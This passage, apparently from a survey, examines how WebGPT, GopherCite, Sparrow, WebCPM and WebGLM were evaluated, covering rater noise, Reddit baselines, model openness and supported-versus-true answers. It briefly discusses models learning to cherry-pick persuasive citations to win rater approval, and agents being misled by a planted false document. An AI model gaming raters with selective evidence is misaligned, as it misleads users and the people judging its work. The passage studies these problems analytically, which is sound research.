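Nakano and colleagues considered the comparison with demonstrators more meaningful than the one with Reddit, for four reasons:

- **Fact-checking.** Accuracy is hard to judge without references, and both WebGPT and the demonstrators provided them.
- **Objectivity.** Detailed instructions make it clearer why raters chose one answer over another.
- **Blinding.** WebGPT and the demonstrators write in similar styles, while a WebGPT answer differs from a Reddit post even without its citations.
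- **Intent.** People go to ELI5 for original, simplified explanations, which OpenAI did not want raters to reward, and many questions there get only a few low-effort replies.

The points about style and effort are well supported. The Reddit answer to the question about "bad" words, which OpenAI picked at random, is two sentences recommending a podcast, and an answer like that is easy to beat.

The fact-checking argument is weaker because the Reddit test had stricter instructions about truth. Its raters had to check unfamiliar claims with a search engine, without references to make this easier, while raters in the demonstrator test only had to decide whether claims were supported.

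The detailed criteria make the 56% easier to interpret, but they also narrow its meaning. OpenAI used much the same criteria to instruct the demonstrators, to collect the ratings used to train the reward model, and to choose the winner in the final comparison. The reward model picked the best of 64 attempts, while the demonstrator had one attempt of about 15 minutes. The result shows that, judged by OpenAI's criteria, the model's answers beat those of its paid demonstrators slightly more than half the time. Readers who care more about brevity, or about an explanation that a child could follow, might choose differently.

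The Reddit test partly avoids this circularity, because its raters were new and had to consider what would help the person asking. It is better evidence of how ordinary readers would judge WebGPT's answers, although the Reddit answers they were compared with were weak. The paper concludes that WebGPT "outperforms humans on ELI5", but OpenAI compared the model only with paid contractors and forum users, not with experts on the subjects of the questions.

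### What disagreement among raters does to the 56%

Raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Random rating mistakes pull a preference rate towards 50%, so 56% may understate the model's lead.

Suppose that one answer in each pair is really better, and that each rater picks the wrong one with probability e. Suppose also that raters make their mistakes independently, and that e is the same whichever answer is better. Two raters then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

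(1 − e)² + e² = 0.73

This gives e ≈ 0.16, so each label is wrong about 16% of the time. Now let p be the share of comparisons in which the model's answer is really better. Raters choose the model's answer when it is better and they are right, or when it is worse and they are wrong:

0.56 = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

The solution is p ≈ 0.59. Under these assumptions, rater noise hides about three points of WebGPT's lead.

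This is only an illustration, and its assumptions are generous. It leaves out ties and counts every disagreement as a mistake, although Xu and colleagues found that experts often disagree because they value different things. The agreement rate also comes from about 100 tasks that OpenAI gave to all its labelers, which may have been easier or harder than the comparisons behind the 56%.

The result depends most on the assumption that raters err equally in both directions. If they instead favor the model's style, they might wrongly choose the model's answer 22% of the time when the demonstrator's is better, but wrongly choose the demonstrator's only 11% of the time when the model's is better. These error rates fit the published figures (73% agreement between raters and a 56% win rate for the model) as well as equal ones do, but they imply that the model's answers were actually better in only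 51% of comparisons.

OpenAI's researchers agreed with the labelers 74% of the time, and the labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the labelers would be wrong 26% of the time, and two labelers making independent mistakes would agree only about 62% of the time. So either the researchers made mistakes too or the labelers shared some of theirs. Collecting more ratings from the same people would average out the independent mistakes but not the shared ones.

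### References as help for raters, and as a way to persuade them

Nakano and colleagues made references central to WebGPT because they expected this to improve raters' feedback. Judging whether references support an answer is easier than judging whether the answer is true, and it is easier to write clear rules for. Raters should therefore agree more often, and a developer should need fewer ratings. The researchers did not report the obvious test of this, in which raters judge the same answers with and without references.

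They also argued that references make the system more transparent. Users can follow up the sources, and anyone with the browsing record can see how the model arrived at its answer.

Their own objection is that a model can learn to cherry-pick references that raters find convincing. If three good studies found that a food supplement had no benefit and a fourth found that it did, a model could quote the fourth accurately, from a reputable site, and support every claim in its answer. Neither the rater nor the reward model would receive the other three studies. If raters prefer such answers in comparisons, training makes them more common.

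Nakano and colleagues expected the problem to get worse with harder or more subjective questions. As a remedy they suggested debate, in which models are trained to find evidence both for and against a claim, so that the rater no longer depends on one model's selection of evidence. They also warned that citations make answers look more authoritative, and that people already tend to rely too much on automated advice.

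OpenAI's researchers saw early signs of cherry-picking in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. To study this, they wrote three questions about each of 10 conspiracy theories and 10 common misconceptions: one skeptical, one neutral and one that took the belief for granted. (The stated total is 60 questions, but the paper lists 21 topics.) The three WebGPT models answered the questions, and the researchers labeled an answer inaccurate if they could not easily verify more than about a quarter of its main claims.

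Questions that took the belief for granted tended to get inaccurate answers more often. But all three models, especially the larger ones, rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them. There was no clear sign that a question's stance changed how often they did so. The experiment therefore only partly supports the paper's statement that WebGPT usually accepts a question's assumptions.

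The experiment is also very small, as Nakano and colleagues acknowledged. Each model gave about 20 answers per stance, so two stances would have to differ by around 30 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The questions differed in more than stance, too. The neutral question about the moon landing asks when it happened, which an encyclopedia can answer, while the affirming one asks why the government faked it. The researchers did not examine which sources the models had passed over, so the results are at best indirect evidence of cherry-picking.

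In another small study, OpenAI asked the plain cloned 175B model 64 times what a wedding looks like. Twenty answers mentioned America or Americans, and only four focused on another named culture. The answer with the highest reward model score mentioned variety only by noting that there is no standard *American* wedding. An accurate, well-referenced answer can still leave out weddings in most of the world.

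### What OpenAI released

OpenAI released enough for outsiders to study the raters' choices, but not enough to run the system.

| Item | Released? | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 19,578 of 21,548 | Still on the data-sharing site Hugging Face in September 2025 |
| Sample answers | Yes, in an online viewer | On a web page that the paper links to |
| Instructions for the Reddit comparison | Yes | Printed in full in the paper |
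| Detailed instructions for demonstrations and comparisons | Yes | In separate documents that the paper links to |
| Hyperparameters (training settings) | Yes | Printed in the paper |
| Demonstrations | No | Held by OpenAI |
| Browser code | No, only a description | Held by OpenAI |
| Weights of the WebGPT and reward models | No | Held by OpenAI |

Unlike the items printed in the paper, the viewer and the detailed instructions are available only while the linked pages stay online. The comparisons are less likely to be lost because they are also on Hugging Face. OpenAI's verified account there listed them among its 12 datasets in September 2025, with a last update in December 2022. None of the other 11 contained the demonstrations.

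The 19,578 comparisons are those that OpenAI had marked as suitable for reward modeling by the end of the project. Each record gives the question, both answers, the quoted passages with their page titles and domain names, and a score for how strongly the rater preferred one answer. It doesn't include the searches, the clicks or the pages that the model read without quoting. Outsiders therefore can't investigate cherry-picking by studying what the model ignored, so the transparency that Nakano and colleagues described was mostly available to OpenAI.

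Repeating the TruthfulQA test with answers cut off at 100 tokens, or asking each of the 60 stance questions ten times, would require access to the model itself.

Rebuilding the original WebGPT has become harder since 2021. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists the original GPT-3 models among those that OpenAI has retired. Most people have also lost access to the search service WebGPT used. According to Dubois, in *Microsoft Retires Bing Search APIs Today*, only the largest existing customers, such as the search engine DuckDuckGo, kept theirs. Microsoft directs everyone else to a service that feeds Bing data into an AI agent's responses, but WebGPT needed a plain list of results to click on.

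### The case for restricting access

Nakano and colleagues mention limiting access as a way to protect users. WebGPT could reinforce biases or confirm what a user already believed, and they thought that controlling who used it and designing applications carefully might reduce the harm. This is a stronger reason to be careful about a public product than to keep the system from researchers who want to measure those biases.

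Web access is a stronger argument for withholding the weights. OpenAI's browser could not fill in forms, but anyone with the weights could connect the model to one that could, and OpenAI could not take the weights back. The researchers judged the risk from WebGPT itself to be very low, so the argument applies mainly to more capable successors.

Developers also have commercial incentives to keep models private. *Publication decisions for large language models* gives a 70% probability that the top three developers will be more closed in each future year than at the time of writing, because these incentives grow as models improve. But it also argues that the weights of existing models probably don't matter much to leading rivals, which are limited more by computing power and talent. Google and DeepMind had built models better than GPT-3 before anyone openly published a model similar to it.

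A developer could restrict public use and still give researchers access, but that access can be fragile, as it was with Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. OpenAI released Codex in August 2021, and nearly a hundred papers used it, according to *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026). OpenAI later withdrew it from general use. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* notes that researchers could still apply for access, but only for an unspecified "limited period of time". At the time, OpenAI kept fixed versions of its newer models for only three months, less time than many research projects take.

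### The case against closed baselines

WebGPT is neither open nor reasonably reproducible, as Rogers (2023) defines those terms in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*. Rogers proposed a rule for peer reviewers: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline." A baseline is an existing system that researchers compare a new one with. An open model, for Rogers, is one that people can download, run offline and share even if the developer withdraws it, with documented versions and training data. A model is reasonably reproducible if its creators have published enough for someone with the necessary computers to rebuild it.

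Rogers mainly argues that differences between systems' results are hard to explain. If a new system beat the same demonstrators 60% of the time, its developers could not tell whether their method was better than WebGPT's or whether they had used a larger model, more data or a better search engine. They also could not rule out that one of the systems had been trained on the test data. ELI5's threads were online by July 2018 and OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, so GPT-3's training data may have included some of the Reddit answers. WebGPT's browser blocked pages that contained those answers, but it could not remove anything the model had memorized.

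Michaelov and colleagues divide the difficulties into three problems. The versioning problem is that a closed model can disappear, or change while keeping the same name. They cite a test of recognizing prime numbers on which scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. WebGPT's published answers avoid this problem because they stay the same. The credit assignment problem is that outsiders can't separate the language model from the other parts of a product. In WebGPT, those parts include Bing, the page filters, the reward model and the 64 attempts. The information restriction problem is that outsiders see only a closed system's text, while many tests need the probabilities the model assigned to different words, or access to its internal workings.

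Closed systems are often the best available, so leaving them out could make a mediocre result look impressive. To address this, Rogers would have researchers say plainly that they are claiming an improvement over the best open system. Rogers, like Michaelov and colleagues, also accepts a closed model's score as proof that a level of performance is possible. WebGPT's 56% shows in this way that in 2021 a model with a search engine could satisfy trained raters about as well as paid people could. It is a poor target for later systems because nobody outside OpenAI can test WebGPT and a newer system on the same fresh questions.

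Another objection is that running a large open model takes expensive computers and some expertise, while anyone with an account can use a closed one. Michaelov and colleagues reply that cheap access is little help if the results are unreliable, and that several companies now run open models for others at low prices. Access to weights also makes other kinds of research possible. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required such access.

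Open weights alone don't guarantee a fair comparison. Michaelov and colleagues point out that an open-weight model may also have seen the test questions, and that researchers often need its training data to check.

Rogers calls independent analysis of commercial systems "strictly necessary", but worries that companies will use published failures to patch individual examples without fixing the cause. Michaelov and colleagues think closed systems are often the right choice for studying how AI affects people, because those are the systems people use.

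ACL Rolling Review, which organizes peer review for the main language technology conferences, has adopted a milder version of Rogers's rule. Under its guidelines, reviewers should ask for a comparison with a closed model only if it bears directly on the paper's claims. For example, a reviewer could ask for one if a paper claimed to beat every existing system, but not if it claimed only to improve on open ones.

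## GopherCite: similar training, scores that cannot be compared

In March 2022, three months after OpenAI published WebGPT, Google's AI lab DeepMind published GopherCite, which answers a question and supports the answer with a quotation from a web page. DeepMind built it from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). Like OpenAI, DeepMind used human comparisons, a reward model and best-of-n, and compared the system's answers with top-voted Reddit answers to ELI5 questions. GopherCite's preference rate was 42.9%, far below WebGPT's 69%, but the two tests differed too much for these figures to show which system was better.

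### One search and one quotation

WebGPT writes its own search queries and follows links, whereas GopherCite's software sends the user's question to Google Search, adding only a restriction on which sites may appear. For ELI5 questions it excluded Reddit, as WebGPT's browser did. The software fetches up to ten pages, and the model writes several answers, each based on as much of a single page as fits in its input. The reward model scores the answers, and the user sees the highest-scoring one.

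Each response is a single string of text containing a short answer, the title of a page and a quotation from it, with special markers between the parts. A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of a response is a product of two terms:

P(answer, quotation | question, pages) = P(answer | question, pages) × P(quotation | answer, question, pages)

The model therefore writes the answer first and then a quotation to go with it. Menick and colleagues point out that their method doesn't guarantee that the model based its answer on the quotation. The answer may come from another part of the page, or from something Gopher memorized in training. A reader can use the quotation to check the answer, but not to find out how the model arrived at it.

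To keep quotations verbatim, the researchers used constrained sampling. While GopherCite is writing a quotation, the software rules out any token that would not match a continuous run of text in the source, but it allows any token in the answer. Even without the constraint, the fine-tuned model copied quotations perfectly about 75% of the time. The constraint was a prototype with some features missing, so the researchers also penalized misquotations, wrong titles and empty quotations during reinforcement learning.

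A verbatim quotation can still fail to support the claim it is attached to, and much newer models also have this problem. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models support clinical claims with exact quotes. The quotes that Claude Opus 5 attached fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. The figure rose to 85.1% when a second model searched the sections Claude had already read for evidence that Claude had left out of its quotes.

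### Training on the model's own answers

Menick and colleagues used Gopher to generate training data instead of paying people for demonstrations, as OpenAI had. They put a few worked examples in its prompt, had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotations, and asked contractors which ones were good. They fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 good answers, which taught it the format. They then did four rounds of human rating, reward modeling and reinforcement learning for short-answer questions, and two more for ELI5.

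Raters judged each answer on two criteria before choosing between a pair:

- An answer is plausible if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation.
- An answer is supported if the quotation is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true.

The reward model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 33,242 pairs of answers. It predicts which answer raters will prefer and whether each answer is both supported and plausible. Like the raters, it is given the question, the answer and the quotation but not the rest of the page.

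Only 5,338 of GopherCite's pairs, or 16%, used ELI5 questions, compared with 98% of WebGPT's comparisons. More than half used questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of questions people typed into Google, most of which have short factual answers.

The researchers generated another 5,817 pairs automatically from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which people had marked claims as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. For example, they turned the claim that Roman Atwood is a content creator into the question "Who is Roman Atwood?" and paired the claim with its negation, giving both answers the same quotation. The answer that agreed with the FEVER label counted as preferred. When the researchers rated 50 such pairs themselves, they agreed with the automatic label 87% of the time. Besides these pairs, GopherCite's reward model was trained on about 27,400 human comparisons, most of them on short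 questions, while WebGPT's was trained on about 16,000 on long ones.

### Raters chosen for agreeing with the researchers

Menick and colleagues collected all the human comparisons from people they called "super raters". They recruited these raters from a crowdsourcing platform, accepting only people in the UK who spoke English as a first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. In the first round, 100 candidates rated 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated. To pass, a candidate had to match the researchers at least 85% of the time on support, on plausibility and on overall preference, leaving out ties. Only 24 passed, and three more rounds brought the pool to 113 people.

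The exam had only 20 comparisons, so someone who agreed with the researchers on preferences 75% of the time in the long run would still have about a 23% chance of matching them on 17 or more, though passing on all three criteria would be harder. The 85% threshold therefore doesn't show that super raters went on agreeing with the researchers that often. It also doesn't show that they were better than OpenAI's contractors, whose 74% agreement with researchers was a measured average that counted ties.

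Super raters rated both the training data and the Natural Questions test, so a high score on that test shows that GopherCite satisfies people who share its developers' judgment. For the ELI5 and TruthfulQA tests, Menick and colleagues brought in new raters, who only had to get three of four easy practice examples right, and about 85% passed. The ELI5 result is therefore better evidence of how people outside the project judge the answers.

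### How often the answers were supported

The main results give the share of questions for which most raters found the answer both supported and plausible. The margins are 90% intervals.

| System | Natural Questions (115 questions) | ELI5 (121 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, one answer | 50.4% ± 7.7 | 36.4% ± 7.2 |
| Reinforcement-learned model, one answer | 60.9% ± 7.5 | 46.3% ± 7.5 |
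| Fine-tuned model, best-of-64 | 80.0% ± 6.1 | 57.9% ± 7.4 |
| Reinforcement-learned model, best-of-n | 74.8% ± 6.7 (n = 64) | 66.9% ± 7.0 (n = 16) |
| Human-made answer and evidence | 83.5% ± 5.7 | not tested |

Best-of-n helped GopherCite a great deal, as it had WebGPT. Reinforcement learning was more useful for GopherCite than OpenAI had found it for WebGPT. The model trained with it beat the plain fine-tuned model on ELI5 at every number of samples tested, but fell behind on Natural Questions once both used best-of-64, perhaps because the researchers had trained it with four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions.

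The Natural Questions test is too small to distinguish GopherCite's score of 80.0% from the human score. Both headline figures are probably a little high, because Menick and colleagues picked the best version for each dataset using ratings on the test questions. The Natural Questions test also shrank from 307 questions to 115, because raters could skip questions and the researchers kept only those with ratings for every system. If raters tended to skip confusing questions, the remaining ones were easier than average.

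GopherCite can also decline to answer. If its best answer's reward model score falls below a threshold, it replies "I don't know" instead. Developers can adjust the threshold to control how many questions it declines. When GopherCite answered about 70% of the questions, the share of its answers that were both supported and plausible rose to about 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5.

That improvement requires withholding some good answers. Out of 115 Natural Questions items, GopherCite gave about 92 good answers and 23 bad ones. If it answers only 80 questions and 72 of those answers (90%) are good, it has withheld about 20 good answers to avoid 15 bad ones. The trade-off is better on ELI5, where, by the same arithmetic, it withholds about 13 good answers to avoid 23 bad ones. The 90% figure is higher than the human score of 83.5%, but the human answers covered every question. Menick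 and colleagues left for future work a comparison with people who could also decline to answer.

### Why 42.9% and 69% do not rank the systems

Menick and colleagues warned that "the reported pairwise preference numbers are not comparable" with OpenAI's, because the questions, raters and procedures differed. Both teams counted a tie as half a win, but little else was the same:

| | WebGPT (69%) | GopherCite (42.9%) |
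|---|---|---|
| Reddit answers | Top-voted answers in the ELI5 test set | Top-voted answers with links, never edited, 316 to 1,313 characters long |
| Citations | Removed from WebGPT's answers | Shown in both answers, in the same format |
| Fact-checking | With a search engine, for any claim that wasn't obvious | None outside the rating app |
| Model's answer | Usually a paragraph, which can cite several quotations | A short answer and one quotation |
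| Criteria | Accuracy, ease of following, usefulness to the person asking | Plausibility first, then qualities such as helpfulness, fluency and being convincing |

The choice of Reddit answers probably matters most. Menick and colleagues wanted human answers that cited evidence as GopherCite does, so they dropped every question whose top answer had no link to an outside source. They expected the remaining questions to be clearer and easier to answer with evidence, but the human answers to be better than usual. OpenAI did not filter questions this way, so it also compared WebGPT with low-effort answers.

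A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that one system wins 80% of its comparisons with ordinary Reddit answers and 43% with carefully sourced ones. If 70% of the answers in a test are ordinary, its preference rate is

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 43% ≈ 69%

If the test includes only the sourced answers, the same system scores 43%. The whole gap between WebGPT's and GopherCite's scores could therefore come from the answers they were compared with. Nobody has measured these win rates, so the example shows only that the published figures are consistent with two equally good systems.

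The format may have hurt GopherCite as well. The researchers joined each answer and its quotation into one text to make it look like a Reddit post. When asked why Swiss watches are so sought after, GopherCite answered that they cover the entire price range, from entry-level models to luxury timepieces, and then quoted a page with almost the same words. The quotation repeated the answer, whereas a Reddit answer of equal length can use all of its text to explain. According to Menick and colleagues, raters' preferences often depended more on an answer's structure than on its content.

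The different rules on fact-checking could favor either system. OpenAI's raters looked up claims, which would penalize a confident but false Reddit answer. DeepMind's raters could not search or open the links, and DeepMind instructed them that convincing answers are better. They could consider how reliable a link looked, but not whether the page supported the answer.

WebGPT may still have been the better system for ELI5 questions. It could search several times and combine sources, which suits questions that need an explanation. To test this, the same raters would have to compare both systems' answers to the same questions. Outsiders generally can't arrange that because both systems are closed. DeepMind did publish GopherCite's answers to both test sets along with the ratings, so anyone can judge those answers again. But they can compare them directly with WebGPT's only on questions that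 also appear among the sample answers OpenAI published.

The 42.9% figure has a 90% interval of 35.5% to 50.3%, so it is only weak evidence that raters preferred the Reddit answers.

### Supported is not the same as true

Menick and colleagues tested the difference by having people rate the same TruthfulQA answers in two ways. In the first, raters saw each answer with its quotation and judged whether it was plausible and supported, the usual criteria. In the second, raters saw the answer without the quotation, next to the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was truthful and informative.

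| | Gopher | GopherCite (fine-tuned, best-of-16) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and plausible | not applicable | 59.3% |
| Truthful | 31.0% | 22.4% |
| Informative | 82.2% | 96.9% |
| Truthful and informative | 21.2% | 22.2% |

At least 36.9% of all answers (59.3% minus 22.4%) were supported and plausible but untruthful, even if every truthful answer was also supported and plausible. That is more than six in ten of the supported and plausible answers. TruthfulQA is designed to provoke such mistakes, so the proportion would be lower for ordinary questions.

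When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer plausible and supported, but not true. Their instructions were not to mark an answer as supported if they knew it was false. Their comments suggest that they knew this one was false but counted the slogan as support anyway. GopherCite also answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, quoting a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

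Clearer instructions might fix some of these ratings, but Menick and colleagues saw a deeper problem in the task itself. GopherCite has to quote a source, and it can find one for the false claim that Red Bull makes people grow wings more easily than a page stating that it doesn't. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it", because someone had written an article debunking the myth that we use only 10%.

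A true answer can also lack support. Asked for a West Yorkshire town on the River Aire that is home to a rugby league team, GopherCite correctly answered Castleford, but its quotation mentioned only the team, so raters marked the answer as unsupported. Some true claims can't be supported by any short quotation. For example, showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher would require listing the occupations of all the presidents.

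DeepMind's announcement, *GopherCite* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), suggests that a future system could ask users whether they want the literal truth or what is true within a Red Bull advertisement. This would help with slogans and fiction, but less with pages that are wrong. GopherCite passed search results to the model regardless of their source, and raters saw a page's title but not its address.

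WebGPT's answers were both truthful and informative 54% of the time. The scoring methods differed here too, so the 32-point gap with GopherCite is unreliable, but each team also tested the model it had started from. WebGPT scored far above GPT-3, while GopherCite scored almost the same as Gopher. Nakano and colleagues credited WebGPT's improvement to more reliable sources, which they thought came from Bing's filtering and their own instructions about trustworthy references. If they were right, citations improve truthfulness only when the system also favors good sources.

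Newer systems have the same weakness. *DRNOISE* (2026) found that a single plausible but false document can lead deep research agents to a false conclusion, even on tasks they had previously solved. Some agents adopted the false conclusion after retrieving the evidence against it. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) treats false but credible-looking material as an ordinary hazard of research on the open web, so the danger isn't limited to documents someone has planted.

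### Sparrow's measure of support

DeepMind used the same criteria of support and plausibility for Sparrow, a closed system that holds conversations and can answer follow-up questions. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues built it from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and described it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). For each reply, Sparrow generates four candidates without searching and four from Google results, each of these using a fragment of up to 500 characters from around Google's snippet. One reward model predicts which reply people will prefer, and another predicts whether a reply breaks any of 23 rules, such as not giving financial advice. Sparrow gives the reply with the best combined score, so this selection also determines whether the user sees any evidence.

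When Sparrow gave evidence, raters judged 78% of its answers supported and plausible. That figure is based on 220 replies, so its 90% interval is about ±4.6 points; the paper gives ±2.8, which matches one standard error. The 78% excludes replies where raters thought evidence was needed but Sparrow gave none. Sparrow provided evidence in 84% of the cases that needed it, so about 66% of those cases got a supported and plausible answer with evidence. GopherCite had to include a quotation whenever it answered, so its 66.9% on ELI5 and Sparrow's 78% don't measure the same thing.

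Glaese and colleagues also compared the two systems on GopherCite's ELI5 test, using its rating procedure and making Sparrow search every time. GopherCite scored 59% on 121 questions, down from 66.9% in the original test. The drop could be due to chance, but it shows how much a score can change when the same company repeats its evaluation. Sparrow scored 54%, yet raters preferred its answers to GopherCite's 63% of the time, with a 90% interval of 56% to 70%. Sparrow also chose from only four candidates, while GopherCite chose from 16. GopherCite therefore ranks higher on support and Sparrow on preference, though the difference in support is too small to be sure of.

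Evidence can support an answer that is false, so some of the researchers fact-checked 100 conversations in which people had asked Sparrow factual questions. They ignored Sparrow's evidence, looked up its claims in outside sources, and judged about 80% of its answers true or mostly true. They called this a coarse measure, made by Sparrow's own developers on questions not designed to trick it. They also published the transcripts with their ratings, so outsiders can check the same claims even though they cannot run Sparrow.

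## WebCPM and WebGLM: rebuilding WebGPT without access to it

In 2023 two groups centered on Tsinghua University published systems modeled on WebGPT. Both had to work from the paper and other material OpenAI had put online. WebCPM recreates the browser and the demonstrations in Chinese. WebGLM drops the browsing and replaces the paid human work with cheaper substitutes. The WebGLM paper also compares the system with WebGPT, using answers that OpenAI had published.

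### A browser and demonstrations in Chinese

In *WebCPM*, Qin, Cai and colleagues (2023) wrote that WebGPT "still remains mysterious to the community" because OpenAI had not published its interface, dataset or trained models. OpenAI had in fact released most of its comparisons, but those show only finished answers, and a model that learns to browse needs recordings of people browsing.

WebCPM's browser, like WebGPT's, is text-only, sends queries to Bing and allows up to 100 actions. It shows three search results or 500 Chinese characters of a page at a time. Qin and colleagues dropped the find-in-page command because their annotators hardly used it, and added a Merge command for quotations that run across two screens.

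They also recorded scrolling differently. OpenAI had combined a demonstrator's consecutive downward scrolls into one command. Qin and colleagues objected that the demonstrator had looked at each screen before deciding to go on, while a model trained on the combined command is never shown the screens in between.

Finding questions for WebCPM was harder than expected. Chinese forums have plenty of long questions, but a Bing search for one often turned up several well-organized answers, even with the main forums blocked. The 23 annotators therefore read questions from Reddit's ELI5 forum and wrote new ones in Chinese. The browser hid results from Reddit. Eight inspectors checked the work and sent answers back for revision until they met the instructions.

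Inspectors rejected 22.4% of the new questions, annotators could not find enough information for 26.2%, and inspectors then removed 25% of the recorded sessions. If each percentage applies to what remained after the previous step, about 43% of the questions survived. The final dataset has 5,500 question-answer pairs, 15,372 quotations and 125,954 browser actions, or about 23 actions per question. It is close in size to OpenAI's set of 6,209 demonstrations, and anyone can download it.

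### Three models to search and one to write

WebGPT uses one model for everything. Qin and colleagues divided the search among three:

- The first model reads the state of the browser and picks one of ten actions.
- If that action is a search, a second model writes the query.
- If it is a quotation, a third model writes the first and last few words of the passage, and the software finds the text between them.

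A fourth model then writes the answer from the collected quotations. Because the search models sometimes quote irrelevant passages, Qin and colleagues mixed quotations from unrelated questions into the fourth model's training data. In 43.7% of cases, annotators judged its answers more relevant than those of a model trained without the unrelated quotations, and in 18.0% they judged them less relevant.

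The division lets the researchers test each part without a live search engine. They give a model the recorded browser state and compare its choice with the annotator's next action. The best model they tried, the 10-billion-parameter CPM, picked the annotator's action about 60% of the time. This probably understates its ability, since scrolling on and opening another result may both be sensible at the same point.

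### Why 32.5% cannot confirm or refute 56%

Eight annotators compared the system's answers to the test questions with the human ones. They also judged answers that the same writing model produced from two other sets of quotations.

| Who collected the quotations | System preferred | Equal | No worse than human |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebCPM's search models | 19.0% | 13.5% | 32.5% |
| Human annotators | 16.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
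| A single Bing search, ranked by keywords | 7.5% | 18.0% | 25.5% |

The headline 32.5% counts every tie in the system's favor, whereas OpenAI's 56% counts a tie as half a win. Scored OpenAI's way, WebCPM's preference rate is about 26%. The two evaluations also differ in most other respects:

| | WebGPT | WebCPM |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Chinese |
| Size of the model | 175 billion parameters | 10 billion parameters |
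| Training on preferences | Reward model, best-of-64 | None |
| Human opponent | Demonstrators' answers | Annotators' answers, revised until inspectors approved |
| Raters | Contractors following a seven-step procedure | Eight annotators giving one overall judgment |

Qin and colleagues left preference training for future work, so the natural counterpart to WebCPM is WebGPT's plain cloned model. OpenAI did not report how often that model's answers were preferred to the demonstrators', but its other results allow a rough estimate. The best-of-64 model was preferred to the demonstrators 56% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.24 points on the reward model's scale, and to the cloned model 68% of the time, a lead of 0.75 points. The cloned model should therefore trail the demonstrators by about 0.51 points and win about 37% of comparisons with them. Going from 175 billion parameters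 to 10 billion halves the model about four times, and subtracting 0.09 points for each halving lowers the estimate to about 29%.

That is close to WebCPM's 26%, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The calculation assumes that preferences follow the reward model's formula and that a smaller size hurts a Chinese model as much as it hurts GPT-3. It shows that WebCPM's low score is compatible with OpenAI's high one, but a score of 50% would also have been compatible if the human answers had been weaker.

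WebCPM's own test shows how much the result depends on the human answers used for comparison. Qin and colleagues ran the same system on 400 questions from DuReader, an older Chinese dataset, choosing ones whose human answers were longer than 400 characters. Annotators preferred the system's answer 47.5% of the time, with no ties. Qin and colleagues took the difference from 32.5% as a sign that their own annotators had written better answers than DuReader's.

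The comparisons within the first table are more informative than the headline figure because the writing model and search engine stay the same. Searching repeatedly beat a single search by 7 points, about twice the standard error. Using quotations collected by people added another 13 points, all from ties. Because the writing model then had the annotators' own material, it often matched their answers but seldom beat them.

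### WebGLM replaces browsing with one search

Liu, Lai and colleagues (2023) wanted WebGLM to be cheap to build and quick to use. They based it on GLM, a language model with 10 billion parameters.

WebGLM sends the user's question to Google once instead of browsing. It downloads the resulting pages (usually fewer than ten) in parallel and splits them into paragraphs. A small model called Contriever then turns the question and each paragraph into lists of numbers and scores how well they match. The five highest-scoring paragraphs become the references.

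Liu and colleagues checked the top five paragraphs from Contriever alone for 200 questions and found that only 68.6% were relevant. When they gave GPT-3 the same five paragraphs and asked for an answer with citations, it mostly left out the irrelevant ones, and its selections were correct 90.2% of the time. So they trained Contriever to give high scores to the paragraphs that shared the most words with GPT-3's answers. This raised human ratings of correctness for WebGLM's final answers only slightly, from 2.732 to 2.757 on a scale from 0 to 3.

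A single search takes about 5 seconds. Liu and colleagues could not time WebGPT, but OpenAI's sample page showed enough of the browsing for them to count its commands. On average the 175B model searched 3.82 times per question, opened 6.96 links and wrote 580 tokens. GPT-3 wrote about 20 tokens per second, so they estimated

580/20 + (3.82 × 1.81) + (6.96 × 2.38) ≈ 52 seconds,

where 1.81 and 2.38 are the seconds that WebGLM needed for a search and for fetching pages. The second number is probably too high for WebGPT, since it is the time to load a whole batch of pages, including slow ones. On the other hand, the estimate covers one attempt, and the best WebGPT model made 64. Running them one after another would take almost an hour.

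Three quarters of WebGPT's tokens went into copying quotations. The 175B model issued an End command only 0.43 times per question, so more than half of its sessions must have stopped at one of the browser's limits. Its sessions averaged about 34 actions, far below the maximum of 100, which suggests that the limit on the total length of references stopped most of them.

### Machine-written answers in place of demonstrations

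Liu and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate examples for teaching WebGLM to write cited answers. Each prompt to text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, contained one worked example, five references found by Contriever and a question from the ELI5 training set. The prompts produced 83,000 answers.

Some of these answers cited the wrong reference, or one that did not exist. Liu and colleagues corrected the citations by matching each part of an answer to the references it shared the most words with. They then discarded answers that overlapped too little with their references, cited too few of them or had too many wrong citations, which left 45,000. In a sample of 210, this raised the human rating for citation accuracy from 2.37 to 2.69 out of 3.

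The filter has the same weakness as ROUGE scores for long answers. Adding "not" to a copied sentence reverses its meaning but barely changes the overlap. The filter also can't detect false references.

Using machine-written examples made WebGLM cheap to train, but a closed OpenAI model wrote those examples, and WebGLM's skill at writing cited answers partly reflects that model's. The dataset is public, however, so others can train on it without access to the OpenAI model.

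### Forum votes in place of expert comparisons

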